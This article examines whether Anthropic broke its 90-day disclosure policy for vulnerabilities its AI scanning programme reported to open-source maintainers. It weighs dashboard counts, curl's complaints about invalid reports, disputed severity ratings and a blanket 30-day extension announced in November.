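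It also raises the question of whether Anthropic published on time. Under the old policy, Anthropic would generally wait 45 days after a patch before publishing full details, which could explain why recent patches don't yet appear as fixed. But the dashboard already showed 421 patches when Garrity looked on 8 September, 55 days before the November count. Even if every entry marked fixed in November came from that group, about 200 findings had been patched for more than 45 days without being marked fixed. The estimate is rough because Anthropic removed some duplicates from its totals between the two counts. The policy also allowed a longer wait where users would have trouble installing a patch.

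Secrecy is hardest to defend for these findings because they have a fix, users have had time to install it, and in some cases the maintainer has already published an advisory. Garrity had traced 442 CVE identifiers to Anthropic by 9 November, while the dashboard listed 230 for the whole programme, so some of what is hidden in the ledger may be public elsewhere. Slow bookkeeping is a more likely cause than concealment. Garrity found in September that the ledger's separate lists of identifiers didn't match, and he suspected that nobody was reviewing the ledger closely.

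### Complaints about the reports

If a report turns out to be wrong, there is nothing to publish, so the quality of Anthropic's reports affects how many can be overdue. The most detailed complaints come from Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl. In May, his team spent hours checking five "confirmed" Mythos findings and was left with one low-severity flaw. On 6 November, he said he had received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 made public, 19 described no vulnerability, six described minor vulnerabilities, and nine were awaiting a decision.

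Garrity takes the curl results as evidence against the 94.2% rate. The comparison isn't quite fair, because he also attributes the reports to OSS Scanner, which sends findings that no human has reviewed. When penetration testers checked 97 serious findings from an early version of the scanner, they judged 85 good enough to report under Anthropic's normal policy, 11 real but duplicates, and one invalid. Anthropic arranged and published that test, but OpenSSL maintainer Anton Arapov told Help Net Security that Anthropic's reports, including raw model output, were as good as those from people and sometimes better.

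Both experiences can be true, since a model may understand one project's security rules and misjudge another's. Either way, somebody at curl had to work through all the reports that described no flaw. Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low and medium severity only in public, citing an "avalanche" of reports from all sources. Anthropic acknowledges in *OSS Scanner* that many projects are already overwhelmed, and it recommends the service only to those that can keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

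The complaint about severity is a bigger problem for this audit. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainer had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. The reviewing firms gave exactly the same rating as Claude in 88% of cases. Under its policy, Anthropic generally defers to the maintainer when ratings differ, so a promise about "high- and critical-severity" flaws could cover far fewer findings than the ledger's ratings suggest.

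### The admission of 16 November

Anthropic disclosed the missed deadlines in the fourth paragraph of its post about shorter disclosure windows. Some high- and critical-severity flaws had gone unpublished for more than 90 days, and Anthropic would give the maintainers of the affected software another 30. It would then publish the reports on its dashboard, "in line with our updated policy starting January 1, 2027".

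The timing is slightly ambiguous. If Anthropic told every maintainer on the day of the post, the extra time would end on 16 December, and readers could expect publication then or from 1 January. It is safer to hold Anthropic to the later date. The public counts have apparently not changed since, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) still gave the totals as 5,087 and 629 on 30 November.

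Anthropic did not say how many flaws were overdue or by how long, but the dashboard gives some idea of the scale. By 22 May, Anthropic had sent maintainers 467 findings that outside firms had reviewed, with priority for serious ones. The 90-day windows for these findings ended by 20 August. Any that was still valid, had no extension and remained secret on 16 November was at least 88 days late.

Anthropic also announced no extension or publication date for less serious flaws. The old 90-day window applied to every severity, and the ledger contains more than 450 findings that the reviewing firms rated medium or low. Some of those have presumably passed 90 days as well.

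### The case that Anthropic broke its policy

Anthropic acknowledges that the date passed. Its current policy describes its timelines as aims, but still refers to a "90-day disclosure deadline" for older reports.

In November, after the deadline had passed, Anthropic gave all the affected maintainers a 30-day extension. Its policy allows a 14-day extension for maintainers who ask for one and are making progress, but Anthropic apparently gave this one without a request and without asking about progress. If a company can extend a deadline for everyone after it has expired, it can keep any report from counting as late.

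A maintainer's silence wouldn't excuse the delay either, because under the policy, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator when a maintainer doesn't respond and to publish when the deadline passes. By November, maintainers had left more than 1,400 of Anthropic's reports unanswered, though many of those may be unreviewed findings with no deadline.

Anthropic's own reasoning also counts against it. It is shortening the window because it no longer believes a flaw can stay private for 90 days. If that is right, the overdue flaws are among the most likely to have already been found by someone else, and users of the affected software have been waiting without a warning. Zorz observed that these flaws had outlasted a deadline three times as long as the new one.

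### The case that it did not

The policy states only aims and lets Anthropic adjust deadlines in extenuating circumstances. Anthropic wrote these terms before it had thousands of reports to manage, and receiving more findings than either its reviewers or volunteer maintainers could handle might count as such a circumstance.

Publication could also have harmed the people the policy exists to protect. Most of the reported flaws have no patch. If Anthropic had published a few hundred serious ones over the summer, attackers could have begun trying to exploit them all while small teams tried to fix everything at once. But Anthropic controlled how many reports it sent and could have sent them more slowly. It could also have named the affected projects on day 90 and withheld the details, much as Project Zero does from the first week.

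The argument from harm is also weaker than it appears, because a 90-day deadline means publishing some flaws before they are fixed. Anthropic accepted that risk when it wrote the policy, and it plans to take the same risk in January. The danger might justify delaying disclosure of particular flaws, but it doesn't explain why the whole group passed the deadline without a public statement.

The 30 days themselves have a better defence. After several deadlines had lapsed without consequence, maintainers had reason to think Anthropic wouldn't enforce them. Publishing overnight would have punished them for that reasonable assumption, so a clear warning with a final date was fairer. Anthropic also volunteered the admission. Garrity had suspected missed deadlines since June, but nobody outside Anthropic could have proved them from the ledger.

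### The facts that would decide it

Whether a report was overdue depends mostly on what Anthropic told the maintainer before day 90. If the maintainer asked for more time and Anthropic agreed, the report wasn't overdue until the extension ended. If Anthropic decided on its own to wait and explained why, it could fairly claim to have used its right to adjust the deadline, even if the public never heard. If day 90 passed without a message to anyone, the report was overdue, and the November extension doesn't change that. Anthropic's statement that the flaws "now exceed the deadline" suggests that at least some of them fall in this last group, since a valid extension would have moved the deadline.

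Outsiders would also need to know how many reports were late, when Anthropic sent each one, whose severity rating it used, and how many of the flaws already had a patch. Withholding a medical device flaw because the maker asked for three more months is very different from forgetting to disclose a flaw that a maintainer patched in July.

Anthropic could publish much of this without endangering anyone. For each hidden entry, the ledger could show the date of the report, the current deadline, and the date and reason for any extension. None of these would identify the project. With them, Garrity could have given an exact count in June instead of an estimate.

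Even without those dates, a reader can use the old hashes for a fairly good check in January. Any finding listed as reported in the 8 September ledger will have passed 90 days by 7 December. A reader with a copy of that ledger can pick out the entries that an outside firm rated high or critical and look up their hashes again. Each hash should then lead to a published account or carry a label that Anthropic can explain.
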